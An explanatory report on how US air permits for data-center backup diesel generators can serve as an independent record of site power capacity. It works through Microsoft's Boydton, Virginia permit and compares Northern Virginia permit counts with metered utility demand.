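# Backup generator air permits as an independent record of data-center power capacity

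## Why data centers have backup generators and why the generators need permits

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the electrical and cooling equipment they depend on. The engineering firm HDR puts the power demand of a typical one at 100 to 300 megawatts (MW). Almost every large data center also keeps its own generators, most of them diesel, for when the grid fails. Because these large engines pollute, a state or local agency in the United States usually has to approve them before construction, and the permit lists their number and size. Williams Mullen's *Frequently Asked Air Questions (FAAQs)* (2026), a law firm's guide to these permits, estimates that Virginia alone has permitted more than 9,000 diesel emergency generators at data centers.

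Outsiders are interested in those lists because operators disclose little about the power use of individual sites. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* finds that thirteen of the twenty largest operators publish both an energy-efficiency ratio and a water-use figure. Both are fleet averages, from which nobody can work out the figure for a single building. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS Fact Sheet Raises Concerns about Data Center Impacts* calls California's existing transparency requirements limited. Governments have begun to ask operators for data directly. A study by eu-LISA, the European Union's agency for large IT systems, includes 2024 efficiency figures from an EU reporting scheme.

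When an operator declares its site's capacity or energy use to a government, the government needs some way to check whether the declaration is true. The generator permit could help because a different agency issues it, before construction, to control air pollution. How far it can confirm or contradict a declaration depends on how closely the generators' capacity corresponds to the power that the site's designers planned for.

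### From the grid to the servers

A 100 MW load probably needs its own substation, preferably with two independent feeds from the utility, according to HDR. Transformers at the substation lower the voltage, and switchgear (large breakers and switches) distributes the power across the campus. At NorthTown, a data center planned for San Jose, California, the utility will own a switching station and the developer will own the substation next to it, according to DayZen's *NorthTown Backup Generating Facility SPPE Application* (2025).

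An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) sits between the switchgear and the servers and takes over instantly when the grid voltage drops. It is usually a bank of batteries with power electronics. *Incident Review*, published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in January 2025, describes the batteries as either central units of roughly 2 to 5 MW or many small units of 3 to 4 kW in the server racks. Neither layout can carry the load for long, but the batteries only have to last until a generator is running, which takes 10 to 30 seconds according to IEEE's *Data Center Power*. Some sites replace the batteries with a spinning flywheel, which a clutch connects to a diesel engine.

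According to IEEE, the standard practice is to size the generators for the full facility load. Servers overheat without cooling, so the generators have to run the cooling equipment as well as the computers. Generator capacity is therefore a clue to the whole building's power demand, and only indirectly to that of the computers.

Generators can also start when there is no blackout. On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States, and the line's automatic attempts to reconnect caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. About 1,500 MW of data center load disconnected from the grid. NERC traced most of the loss to controls that typically switch a data center to its backup system after three dips within a minute and keep it there until someone switches it back by hand. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third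 dip and did not return for hours. On July 22, 2026, a line fault in Northern Virginia caused the same kind of transfer, moving about 3,800 MW of data center load to backup power. It was the largest such event that PJM, the regional grid operator, has had.

### Capacity, load and the spares in between

Suppose a data center needs at most 30 MW. Ten 3 MW generators can supply that, but if one fails to start, the site is short of power. So the operator installs twelve. Engineers call this N+2 redundancy, where N is the number of generators the load requires. The twelve generators have a combined rating of 36 MW. The load ratio is the site's maximum load divided by that combined rating, here 30/36, or 0.83.

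The Virginia Department of Environmental Quality's *Data Center Air Permits Guidelines* (2025) describes most data centers as "n+2", meaning they have two more generators than they need. The label alone does not give the ratio of installed to needed generators, because two spares add 20% to a group of ten but 5% to a group of forty.

A hypothetical site with forty 3 MW generators illustrates the other quantities people mean by a data center's "power".

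| Term | Meaning | At the invented site |
|---|---|---|
| Nameplate generator capacity | The sum of the electrical ratings of all generators, spares included | 40 × 3 MW = 120 MW |
| Facility power | The most electricity the whole site can draw at one moment under its design, cooling and lighting included | 100 MW |
| IT power | The part of facility power that goes to computing equipment | 80 MW |
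| PUE (power usage effectiveness) | Facility energy divided by IT energy, here over a year | 525,600 MWh ÷ 438,000 MWh = 1.2 |
| Average load | The power the site draws on average over a year | 60 MW |

Thirty-four of the generators would carry the 100 MW, which leaves six spares. The average load is much lower than the facility power because some server racks are empty or idle and the cooling rarely runs at its limit. The same facility would therefore have 120 MW of generator capacity and an average load of 60 MW on its utility meter over a year.

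PUE is a ratio of energies. The same ratio between capacities is called "peak PUE". At this site it is 100 MW to 80 MW, or 1.25, which is slightly above the annual PUE because designers size the cooling for the hottest days. Estimating IT power from a generator list requires assuming a peak PUE. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average annual PUE of 1.52 among operators who answered, while recent buildings routinely reach 1.3 or better. Weighting by facility size lowers the average to 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). If these annual figures are used as rough substitutes for peak PUE, 100 MW of facility power implies 66 MW of computing at 1.52 and 77 MW at 1.3, so the survey average would probably understate the computing at a large new site.

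NorthTown is a real site close in size to the invented one. DayZen's application lists forty 3 MW generators, eight of them redundant, and two of up to 1.75 MW each for offices and safety systems. Together they come to 123.5 MW, against a maximum demand of 97.3 MW, so the load ratio is 0.79. DayZen describes the whole installation as a 97.3 MW generating facility, which is the maximum demand, not the sum of the generators' ratings. At Great Oaks South, another San Jose site, the applicant proposed 36 standby generators of 3.25 MW, or 117 MW in all, but the California Energy Commission recorded that they could not jointly generate more than 99 MW. A headline figure for "backup capacity" can be either the sum of the ratings or a lower figure like these, so readers have to check which one is meant.

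### How air-pollution law treats the engines

The Clean Air Act, the main US statute on air pollution, requires each state to write a plan for meeting national air-quality standards and to review new pollution sources before construction. State and local agencies issue the vast majority of the resulting permits, according to *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agencies sort sources by their potential to emit, meaning the most pollution a source could release in a year under its permit's limits. A source that reaches a threshold in the statute is "major" and faces stricter federal review than a "minor" source below it. The threshold varies by place and pollutant, and Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) puts it at 100 tons a year in most of Northern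 Virginia.

Emergency generators fit awkwardly into this scheme because they could in theory run all 8,760 hours of a year but in practice hardly run at all. Seitz (1995), in *Calculating Potential to Emit (PTE) for Emergency Generators*, advised EPA's regional offices to assume 500 hours a year as a worst case. Seitz reasoned that, apart from brief tests, these generators run only when utility power is out, and that outages rarely last more than a day. On that assumption, typical generators seldom reach major-source levels by themselves. Seitz added a caveat for sites where many generators could run at the same time, as they could at a modern data center.

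The calculation itself is short:

pollution in tons per year = engine size × emission rate × hours per year ÷ 2,000

In this formula, the emission rate is in pounds per unit of engine output, and 2,000 converts pounds to US tons. Arglass Yamamura's *Emergency Generator Emissions* (2023), an emission sheet for a glass plant in Valdosta, Georgia, gives the inputs for a generator with an electrical output of 1,000 kilowatts (kWe). Its engine delivers 1,838 brake horsepower (bhp), the usual unit for an engine's mechanical output, and emits 4.77 grams of nitrogen oxides per horsepower-hour. That comes to 19.3 pounds an hour, or 4.8 tons a year if the generator runs for 500 hours. Capacity is recorded because the agency needs each engine's size to calculate its emissions this way.

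The two ratings on that sheet are easy to confuse. One bhp is about 0.746 kilowatts, so the engine's mechanical output is about 1,370 kilowatts, over a third more than the electrical rating. A reader who had only the horsepower and converted it directly would overestimate the generator's electrical capacity.

The emission rate depends heavily on the engine's "tier", the federal emission standard it meets. Tier 2 engines are cheaper but pollute more than Tier 4 engines. Barnes (2025), in *Intro to Data Centers and Air Quality*, describes a hybrid that larger and newer sites often choose: a Tier 2 engine with exhaust controls added afterwards, which the industry calls "Tier 4 compliant". Federal rules still allow it to serve only as an emergency generator, while a certified Tier 4 engine may run at other times too. A Virginia DEQ table lists nitrogen oxide rates of 18.0 pounds per MW for Tier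 2 and 1.8 for Tier 4. These rates make sense only per megawatt-hour, and the Valdosta generator's 19.3 pounds from an hour at 1 MW supports that reading.

At those rates, the invented site's 120 MW of Tier 2 generators, at 500 hours a year, have a potential to emit 540 tons of nitrogen oxides annually, more than five times the Northern Virginia threshold. The operator could get below the threshold by using Tier 4 engines, which would cut the total to 54 tons, or by keeping the Tier 2 engines and accepting a limit of about 92 hours a year on each. The Texas environmental agency's *Potential to Emit Guidance Document* (TCEQ, 2008) treats a binding limit on hours or fuel as part of the source's design, so the limit lowers the potential to emit just as a cleaner engine would. A source that stays minor by accepting such limits is called a "synthetic minor", and Williams Mullen reports that most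 emergency generators at large data centers have permits of this type.

Some applicants accept limits very close to the emissions threshold. One permit for the power developer VoltaGrid caps nitrogen oxides at 49.97 tons a year, where the threshold is 50, according to a legal notice from environmental groups described in *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (Harder, 2026).

Tonnage is a poor guide to a site's size because it depends on the tier, the limits and the agency. *Calculating Potential to Emit for Emergency Backup Power Generators* (2019), from the San Francisco Bay Area's regulator, BAAQMD, presumes 100 hours of emergency operation a year, which reduces the 540 tons to 108. The engines are the same in both cases, so the equipment list is a better basis for estimating power than the emission total.

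Running time is also a poor guide to load. Federal rules don't limit an emergency generator's hours during an emergency, but they allow only 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance, up to 50 of which can be used for certain non-emergency purposes. Operators may not run the generators to sell power or reduce the site's peak demand. Most generators stay far below these limits. Barnes puts testing at about 10 hours a year per generator. But the definition of an emergency can be broadened. In spring and summer 2026, the Department of Energy issued orders that could require data centers to run their generators as a last resort during extreme heat, and EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* counts this as emergency use.

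Operators have a fairly strong reason to list every generator they plan to install, because they have no permission to run an unlisted one. They have less reason to avoid listing too many, because each extra engine adds to the site's potential to emit, but a tighter cap on operating hours can offset the increase. Permits may therefore overstate the number of generators at a site more often than they understate it.

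Agencies also have to decide what counts as one site. They group engines under common control on adjoining or nearby land. Virginia DEQ generally treats data centers a quarter of a mile or more apart as separate sources, so one company's cluster of buildings can appear under several permits.

Outsiders can see this information because federal rules require agencies to open the owner's submission to public inspection, advertise it locally and take comments for 30 days. In July 2026 EPA proposed to drop that federal minimum for minor sources and let state and local agencies decide whether, when and for how long the public takes part. The engine calculations would continue, but most large data centers hold minor-source permits, so the record could become harder to find in a state that ended public participation.

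## What one permit records: Microsoft's site at Boydton, Virginia

Microsoft's East Coast Data Center is near Boydton, in Mecklenburg County, Virginia. Virginia DEQ (2023) issued an air permit for it on September 19, 2023. The 23-page permit has 57 conditions and authorizes Microsoft to build and run backup generators at fifteen locations, labeled BN1–BN4, BN6–BN14, BN49 and BN80, which are presumably buildings.

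The permit lists the model, electrical rating and horsepower of every generator. It gives no figure for facility power, IT power or average load, so any estimate of the site's size has to start from that list. Virginia lets applicants keep confidential information out of the public file, and some permits have redacted ratings, but this list is complete.

### The equipment list

| Location | Model | Number | kWe each | bhp each | Electrical output ÷ shaft output | Total MW |
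|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN1–BN4 | Caterpillar 3516C | 11 | 2,500 | 3,633 | 0.92 | 27.5 |
| BN1–BN4 | Caterpillar C32C | 3 | 1,000 | 1,474 | 0.91 | 3.0 |
| BN1–BN4 | Caterpillar 3512C | 3 | 1,500 | 2,206 | 0.91 | 4.5 |
| BN1–BN4 | Caterpillar 3516C | 20 | 2,000 | 2,937 | 0.91 | 40.0 |
| BN6–BN13 | Cummins 2500DQKAN | 60 | 2,500 | 3,640 | 0.92 | 150.0 |
| BN6–BN13 | Cummins 2000DQKAB | 4 | 2,000 | 2,919 | 0.92 | 8.0 |
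| BN6–BN13 | Cummins 750DQCB | 1 | 750 | 1,100 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| BN6–BN13 | Cummins C3000D6e | 40 | 3,000 | 4,307 | 0.93 | 120.0 |
| BN6–BN13 | Cummins 1750DQAD | 2 | 1,750 | 2,922 | 0.80 | 3.5 |
| BN6–BN13 | Cummins 800DQCC | 1 | 800 | 1,183 | 0.91 | 0.8 |
| BN14 | Caterpillar 3516C | 5 | 2,500 | 3,633 | 0.92 | 12.5 |
| BN49, BN80 | Caterpillar 3516C | 15 | 2,500 | 3,633 | 0.92 | 37.5 |
| **All** | | **165** | | | | **408.05** |

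The last two columns and the totals are calculated, since they don't appear in the permit. The 165 generators have a total nameplate capacity of 408.05 MW, an average of 2.47 MW each. The 2,500 and 3,000 kWe models account for 85% of that capacity.

This list is easy to miscount. DEQ splits it into two tables. The first, for equipment "included in the project", has only the fifteen generators for BN49 and BN80, and the second, for "other permitted equipment", has the other 150. Counting only the first table would put the site at 37.5 MW. The reference numbers run from ENG1 to ENG175 but skip ten, perhaps for generators that Microsoft dropped or removed, so the highest number overstates the count. The model name doesn't determine the rating either, since the Caterpillar 3516C is listed at both 2,000 and 2,500 kWe.

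The list doesn't show which generators are spares or what each one powers. The eight generators of 1,500 kWe or less, 9.05 MW in all, may serve offices and other support loads, as the smallest ones at NorthTown do. The list also groups BN6–BN13 into one block of 108 generators and 283.05 MW, so it doesn't show the capacity of any single building there. If the site has any spares, its facility power is below 408.05 MW, but the permit alone doesn't show by how much.

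### From horsepower to kilowatts

The larger Caterpillar 3516C has a 3,633 bhp engine, which delivers 2,709 kW at the shaft. Its listed electrical output is 2,500 kWe, or 92% of the shaft power. Most of the difference is lost in the alternator, which turns the shaft's rotation into electricity, or used by the engine's cooling fan.

The site's engines total 592,886 bhp, or 442 MW, 8% more than its electrical capacity. Multiplying engine power by 0.92 would remove nearly all of the difference here, but that correction isn't safe for every site. The ratio of electrical capacity to engine power is 0.73 for the 1,000 kWe generator at the Valdosta glass plant, compared with 0.91 for Boydton's generators of the same rating.

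The two 1,750 kWe Cummins generators at Boydton have a ratio of electrical output to engine power of 0.80, while all the others fall between 0.91 and 0.93. Their engines are rated at 2,922 bhp, almost the same as the 2,919 bhp of the 2,000 kWe Cummins. Either Microsoft bought generators with unusually large engines for their output, or their electrical or engine rating is wrong.

The permit's emission limits imply that a 1,750 kWe unit burns about 122 gallons of diesel an hour and a 2,000 kWe unit about 140. Both rates equal 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour of electricity, so the 1,750 kWe rating looks right and the horsepower listed with it looks too high. The permit also gives the model's name inconsistently, as 1750DQAD in the equipment list and 1750DQKAD in a table of emission factors. If both 1,750 kWe units were really 2,000 kWe, the site's total would rise by only half a megawatt, about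 0.1%.

### Fuel and emission limits measure running time

Most of the permit consists of limits on fuel and pollution. These limits depend mainly on how long the generators may run, so they are a poor second measure of the site's size.

Take the eleven largest engines at BN1–BN4. Together they may burn 108,785 gallons of diesel in any twelve consecutive months, which is 9,890 gallons each. The permit also allows each one 51.1 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour and 0.29 pounds per gallon of fuel. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the fuel use at full load:

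51.1 lb per hour ÷ 0.29 lb per gallon ≈ 176 gallons per hour

9,890 gallons ÷ 176 gallons per hour ≈ 56 hours per year

The same division for the other eleven rows of the equipment list gives between 56 and 58 hours, whether the generator is rated at 750 kWe or 3,000. The small differences come mostly from rounding in the emission factors. All the rows seem to be based on a single allowance of 57 hours a year, although that figure doesn't appear in any permit condition. The 165 engines' hourly nitrogen oxide limits add up to 8,532 pounds. Over 57 hours, that comes to 243.2 tons, which is exactly the sum of the permit's four annual limits.

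Those are hours at full load, and an engine at part load burns less fuel per hour and can run longer. Microsoft can also divide a group's fuel unevenly among its engines. The eleven engines share about 617 engine-hours, so one could run for several hundred hours if the others stood idle.

The method works for nitrogen oxides but not for every pollutant. The same engines have carbon monoxide limits of 6.1 pounds an hour and 0.15 pounds per gallon. Dividing the first by the second gives 41 gallons of fuel an hour, far too little for a 2,500 kWe generator. The two limits probably assume different engine loads.

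The annual limit for BN1–BN4 follows from the fuel limits in the same way:

| Generators at BN1–BN4 | Fuel limit (gallons per year) | Nitrogen oxides (lb per gallon) | Nitrogen oxides (lb per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 × 2,500 kWe | 108,785 | 0.29 | 31,548 |
| 3 × 1,000 kWe | 12,295 | 0.27 | 3,320 |
| 3 × 1,500 kWe | 17,887 | 0.29 | 5,187 |
| 20 × 2,000 kWe | 157,320 | 0.31 | 48,769 |
| **Total** | **296,287** | | **88,824** |

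Dividing 88,824 pounds by 2,000 gives 44.4 tons, which is the permit's limit. For the other three groups of buildings, the same calculation comes within 2% of the permit's limits, which are 171.0, 7.3 and 20.5 tons.

Without the equipment list, the fuel limit is useful for estimating capacity only if the reader already knows the annual hours of operation. The permit allows the site to burn about 1.59 million gallons a year, and its generators use roughly 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour. A reader who knew about the 57 hours would calculate 398 MW, which is close to the true total. Assuming the Bay Area regulator's 100 hours would give 227 MW, and assuming EPA's 500 hours would give 45 MW.

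The choice of 57 hours may reflect legal thresholds more than any forecast of power cuts. At 243.2 tons, Boydton is well over the 100-ton threshold for a major source. Virginia DEQ (2024) therefore issued the site a federal operating permit in 2024, as Title V of the Clean Air Act requires for major sources, but the site's 2023 construction permit came through the program for minor sources.

A Microsoft site in Georgia suggests how a site can be both a minor and a major source of emissions. The *SIP Application Review* from Georgia EPD, the state's environmental regulator, describes a limit of 249 tons of nitrogen oxides that keeps the site minor for federal construction review, though it still counts as major for its operating permit. Boydton's total is just below that figure, and running each engine for 59 hours would have raised it to 252 tons.

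### How far the ratings bind Microsoft

According to a note under the equipment list, the specifications are "for informational purposes only" and are not enforceable terms of the permit. This matters when using the ratings as evidence, because a difference between a generator's actual rating and its listed one does not alone put Microsoft in violation of its permit.

The underlying regulation, the Virginia Administrative Code's *Permits for New and Modified Stationary Sources*, requires a permit to identify equipment "as thoroughly as possible", including its type, rated capacity and size. It makes these specifications informational unless they form the basis for another term of the permit. The corresponding sentence in the Boydton permit leaves out that exception, but it could well apply there, because the emission limits are tied to engines by model and reference number. It is unclear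 whether a court would treat the ratings as enforceable on that ground.

Several other conditions restrict what Microsoft can install, whatever the status of the ratings:

- Microsoft may not build or run an additional generator of this size without a permit.
- Each engine has an hourly emission limit. A 2,500 kWe Caterpillar may emit 51.1 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour, and an engine as large as the 3,000 kWe Cummins with the same emissions per horsepower would produce about 61. A cleaner engine could be larger and still comply.
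- Microsoft has to keep the make, model, serial number and maximum horsepower of every engine on file, along with its hours, its fuel use and the reason for each run. Inspectors may enter the site and copy these records, which cover the last five years.
- DEQ can revoke the permit if Microsoft knowingly made material misstatements in its application.

The horsepower records would be the best check on the equipment list, but they stay at the site unless DEQ asks for them, so an outsider normally sees only the list.

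For two of the fifteen newest generators, there should be a record of measured output, which is better evidence than the ratings in the equipment list. DEQ required Microsoft to test their exhaust at more than 90% of electrical capacity, record the output in kilowatts, and submit the results.

The rules make it easier to replace a listed generator with a smaller one than with a larger one. Owners can install a replacement of equal or lesser rated capacity without a new permit if they meet certain conditions, such as removing or permanently shutting down the old generator. They must notify DEQ at least 15 days before construction and give both ratings. After a few replacements with smaller generators, the published list could overstate the site's capacity, and the new ratings would be in DEQ's correspondence.

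The ratings at Boydton are fairly good evidence. Microsoft supplied them for a calculation that DEQ reviewed, and it risked losing the permit if it lied. An enforceable limit in megawatts would be stronger evidence, but the permit doesn't have one.

### What counts as one site

The 408.05 MW figure covers what DEQ treats as a single source of pollution. Engines under common control count as one source only if their properties touch or are "adjacent". Neither the state nor EPA has set a distance for "adjacent" that applies to data centers, so DEQ decides case by case.

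In guidance from January 2025, Virginia DEQ set out how it generally decides, assuming the sites have a common owner:

| Distance between property boundaries | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.125 miles | One source |
| Between 0.125 and 0.25 miles | Case by case |
| 0.25 miles or more | Separate sources |

For distances in the middle range, DEQ asks whether the sites together fit the "common sense notion of a plant", a phrase from a 1980 court decision. DEQ measures the distances from the edges of the properties. Two buildings half a mile apart can therefore count as one source if they are on the same large campus, and a land purchase between two campuses could merge their permits even if no generators are added.

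The guidance is not binding. DEQ doesn't plan to reopen earlier decisions because of it, but may do so when boundaries or ownership change. The administrative code forbids owners from arranging their holdings to avoid needing a permit.

Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026) lists current permits for eight other Microsoft sites in Mecklenburg County, each with its own registration number. For one of them, LYH10, Virginia DEQ (2023) approved twenty 3,000 kWe generators and one 500 kWe generator, or 60.5 MW in total. The East Coast permit's 408.05 MW includes none of that capacity, so it is not comparable to a figure for "Microsoft in Mecklenburg County."

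The list of current permits can also lead to double counting. Boydton appears twice, for its 2023 construction permit and its 2024 operating permit. Digital Realty's campus in Ashburn has three construction permits, from 2013, 2016 and 2017, under one registration number, and someone would have to read them to find out whether they cover different generators. It is safest to group permits by registration number and then check which ones replace others.

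### Amendments, phases and expired approvals

The Boydton permit records part of the site's growth in stages, because its introduction lists the applications behind each group of generators. The first application for BN1–BN4 (75 MW) dates from August 2010, for BN6–BN13 (283.05 MW) from June 2014, for BN14 (12.5 MW) from November 2018, and for BN49 and BN80 (37.5 MW together) from May 2022.

The 2023 permit is an amendment, but DEQ reissued the whole document, listing old and new generators together. It supersedes the permit of September 23, 2022. So the latest version gives the site's total, and adding up successive versions would count the older generators several times.

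The procedure for amending a permit depends on the change. An administrative amendment corrects a typing error or updates a name. A minor amendment can transfer an old generator's conditions to its replacement, and the owner can act on it as soon as it files the request. Neither requires public notice, so a reader who follows only public notices would miss some changes. For a significant amendment, such as Boydton's in 2023, the owner must wait for DEQ's approval.

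Virginia DEQ wants developers to describe a phased project in a single application, so a permit can list generators that the owner will not install for years. Developers can't avoid review by applying in small steps, because DEQ adds the steps from the previous five years when it decides whether a new one needs a permit. The stricter major-source program has no fixed cutoff for how far back earlier steps count, and DEQ advises developers to stay below the major-source thresholds at every stage.

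The permit can also lag behind the buildings. Virginia forbids an owner to start building generators, including their foundations and underground pipes, before getting the permit. But the owner may build the server halls first, as long as they do not contain generators that need a permit. A half-finished campus may therefore have no permit yet, or one that covers only its first phase.

Approval lapses if the owner doesn't begin construction within 18 months, stops for 18 months or more, or fails to finish within a reasonable time. For a project with approved phases, the gaps between phases don't count, but construction of each phase must begin within 18 months of its planned start. DEQ can grant extensions.

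The rule removes some abandoned projects from the record, but an owner can satisfy it without starting work at the site. Signing a contract that the owner could not cancel without substantial loss counts as "commencing" construction, so a purchase order may be enough.

The equipment list doesn't show whether Microsoft built the fifteen generators for BN49 and BN80, which account for 37.5 MW, or 9% of the total. Counting from September 2023, Microsoft had until March 19, 2025 to begin construction. The application dates suggest that the 2022 permit may already have covered these generators, in which case the deadline was about a year earlier. To find out whether they were built, an outsider would need the notices that Microsoft must send to DEQ within 30 days of starting construction and within 15 days of starting up the generators.

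The 2023 permit was still on DEQ's list in September 2026, so it is the current record of what Microsoft may build and run at the site. It may allow more than Microsoft has built there.

### What changed in 2026

Virginia now requires cleaner generators at new data centers. Under the Code of Virginia's *Permits for data centers; emission limits for certain engine-generator sets* (2026), DEQ may not approve an application from July 1, 2026 onward unless each generator's emission limit is at least as strict as a "Tier 4 equivalent" unit can meet. Such a unit has exhaust controls for nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and soot, or an equally effective alternative. The environmental consultancy ALL4's *Virginia Air Permitting* (2026) puts the new nitrogen oxide standard at 0.6 grams per horsepower-hour, down from 6. ALL4 adds that older generators don't automatically have to be retrofitted and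 that redundant generators are not exempt from the new standard.

Tonnage is therefore an even poorer guide to size when comparing an old permit with a new one. At 0.6 grams, Boydton's 165 generators would emit about 22 tons of nitrogen oxides a year instead of 243 if they ran for 57 hours, or they could run for about 620 hours and still emit 243 tons.

The new rules should also produce more measurements. Trinity Consultants' *Virginia DEQ Initiate the Process to Revise Presumptive BACT* (2026) reports that, under its draft guidance, DEQ expects exhaust tests on 20–25% of the generators of each type at a data center. At Boydton, it required tests on two of fifteen generators, or 13%. If the new tests record electrical output, as the Boydton tests did, outsiders could check more of the ratings against measured values.

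The label "emergency" is changing too. Virginia DEQ (2025) explains that the state's definition is stricter than EPA's, allowing an emergency generator to run at most 500 hours a year in total, and only for emergencies, testing and maintenance. Trinity expects most new backup generators to be classified as non-emergency under Virginia's rules but as emergency under federal ones. Owners could then use them for commissioning and for the 50 hours of other non-emergency running that federal rules allow, within a fuel cap. A search of new Virginia permits for "emergency generators" could therefore miss most of a site's backup capacity, and generators labeled "non-emergency" could still be backup rather than the site's main power supply.

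Virginia has also made it easier to run emergency generators during planned utility outages. DEQ used to treat these outages as foreseeable and therefore not as emergencies. Virginia DEQ's *Sudden and Reasonably Unforeseeable Events in the Context of Planned Electric Outages* (2026), in effect since January 3, 2026, allows a planned outage to count as an emergency if the data center had no more than 14 days' notice and meets other requirements.

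An operator that relies on this rule has to prepare a plan for DEQ. According to National Law Review's *What Data Center Developers Need to Know* (2025), the plan covers how long the generators will run, which ones the operator will use, and at what rate of their electrical capacity. If DEQ releases these plans, they could show how much generator capacity a site expects to need during an outage, which the equipment list cannot show.

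## Northern Virginia: permitted generators compared with metered demand

Utilities rarely publish a single customer's load, so an outsider cannot easily check Boydton's equipment list against the power the site draws. Virginia's utilities publish the combined demand of their data centers, which makes the check possible for a whole region. Northern Virginia is a good place to try it because it is the largest data center market in the world. In recent years, its data centers' peak demand has been somewhere between a fifth and a third of the generator capacity the state has permitted.

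### How the permits became a research source

Insider (now Business Insider) used the permits to estimate the size of Amazon's data center business in the region. Amazon did not disclose how many data centers it occupied, where they were or how much electricity they used. Insider got the permits from DEQ through a Freedom of Information Act request and counted 102 data centers that Amazon was running, building or planning. Their generators had a combined capacity of more than 4.6 gigawatts (GW), or 4,600 MW.

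Insider estimated power use from generator capacity with the help of Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at UC Riverside, who estimated that a data center uses at least 60% of its generator capacity. This gave a total of at least 2.7 GW. Amazon's spokesman replied "Your estimate is inaccurate" and declined to comment further.

Two industry executives gave Insider higher ratios. Weston Swenson, who runs the data center company Novva, said its sites have about twice as much backup as server load, and that cooling brings the total load to almost 70% of the backup. Sean Brady, of the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield, said generators often match a site's power supply exactly, but that operators use only about 80% of that supply for safety. Applied to Amazon's 4.6 GW, these ratios give about 3.2 and 3.7 GW. Ren's discount is for spare generators, while Brady's is for power that the operator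 chooses not to use.

The Piedmont Environmental Council, a nonprofit that opposes data center sprawl, became interested in the permits because of air pollution. Julie Bolthouse, its director of land use, leads its work on them, which includes an interactive map where residents can look up the permits in their neighborhood. Its *Proposed Increase to Data Center Diesel Generator Use*, an appeal to supporters from late 2025, gives totals for eastern Loudoun County and for the state.

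JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), an audit for the state legislature, based its inventory of data centers mainly on the permits. DEQ gave the auditors a list of data center sites with active permits as of August 2024. The auditors looked up each address in county real estate records to confirm that it was a data center and to find its floor area, then checked the results against company websites, industry trackers and the Piedmont Environmental Council's map. They counted about 150 sites and 340 buildings. They found only a few apparent data centers without a matching permit, so the permits seem to be a nearly complete list of sites.

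The permits have also become easier to find. Virginia DEQ now keeps a list online, though Insider had described the permits as not public. The list had about 195 entries in September 2026, about 90 of them in Loudoun County. It gives each permit's site, number, date and county, but no generator counts or ratings, so finding a total requires reading the permits. A single entry can also cover many buildings, as with one of Amazon's Loudoun permits, which lists seven.

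### Counting the generators

Published totals range from about 4,000 generators to more than 13,000, mostly because they cover different areas and dates. The lowest comes from Virginia DEQ's *Public Notice* (2023), which proposed letting Loudoun's data centers run their generators during certain grid alerts. It estimated that they had 4,021 Tier 2 generators and 130 Tier 4 generators. In September 2025, DEQ gave the Bay Journal a newer count for Loudoun, along with the total capacity. The highest total comes from *Data Center Siting & Transparency* (2026), a briefing by Beall, Bolthouse and other staff of four environmental groups.

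| Date | Area | Generators | Capacity | What the source counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Loudoun County | 4,151 | not given | Generators "located at" data centers | Virginia DEQ |
| 2024 | Virginia | about 8,000 | not given | Permitted generators | JLARC |
| September 2025 | Loudoun County | 5,447 | over 13.6 GW | Permitted generators | Bay Journal |
| Late 2025 | Eastern Loudoun | 4,700 | 12 GW | Permitted generators | Piedmont Environmental Council |
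| Late 2025 | Virginia | nearly 9,000 | not given | Permitted generators | Piedmont Environmental Council |
| June 2026 | Virginia | over 13,000 | not given | Permitted generators | Beall and colleagues |

Loudoun's count rose by 31% between the two DEQ figures. Some of that increase may come from the wording, since "located at" suggests installed generators, while the 2025 figure includes any that have a permit but haven't been installed yet. But DEQ probably took both numbers from its permit files, in which case the increase is real growth in permits.

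The Piedmont Environmental Council's count for late 2025 is lower than DEQ's for September, perhaps because it leaves out the west of the county or because the map lags behind new permits. The two agree closely on the size of a typical generator, at 2.55 MW and 2.50 MW, and Boydton's average was 2.47 MW. This agreement gives some reassurance about the arithmetic, but it is not evidence that the generators have been installed, since both counts are based on the same permits.

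The statewide jump from nearly 9,000 generators to over 13,000 in about half a year is harder to explain, but the 9,000 figure was probably already out of date, even though Williams Mullen's 2026 guide still gives "more than 9,000". JLARC found that Loudoun has about half of the state's industry. If it also has half of the generators, DEQ's Loudoun count of 5,447 implies nearly 10,900 statewide in September 2025, which makes 13,000 by the following June plausible. Developers also had a reason to apply before the stricter emission standard took effect in July 2026.

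The 13,000 figure is still rough. Beall and colleagues cite DEQ's online list, and simply adding up its entries could count some generators twice, as it would at Boydton.

The totals may also include a few generators that aren't for backup. DEQ told the Bay Journal that its database doesn't sort generators by fuel, and the newspaper describes a Vantage data center that uses gas turbines as a main power source. Such on-site, or behind-the-meter, generation would raise the permitted total and lower the demand that the utility meters. The effect was small in 2024, since JLARC knew of only one site in Virginia that got a substantial share of its energy this way.

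### What the utilities metered

Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, has metered its data centers separately since 2013. Their demand reached 2,767 MW in 2022 (Dominion Energy, 2023), and over 80% of it was in Loudoun. *Data Center Forecasting*, a presentation by the head of Dominion's data center practice (Blackwell, 2025), gives 3,183 MW for 2023 and 3,584 MW for 2024, though another of its charts gives 3,514 MW for 2024. These are billing demands, which are based on each customer's own peak. The customers don't all peak in the same hour, so the highest combined load, or coincident peak, is a little lower. Blackwell (2026) puts the coincident peak for 2025 at 4 GW.

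The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative (NOVEC) serves data centers in Loudoun, Prince William, Fairfax and Fauquier counties. NOVEC (2025) reports a coincident peak of 545 MW in July 2022, 1,050 MW in July 2024 and 1,387 MW in July 2025, when it served 67 data centers.

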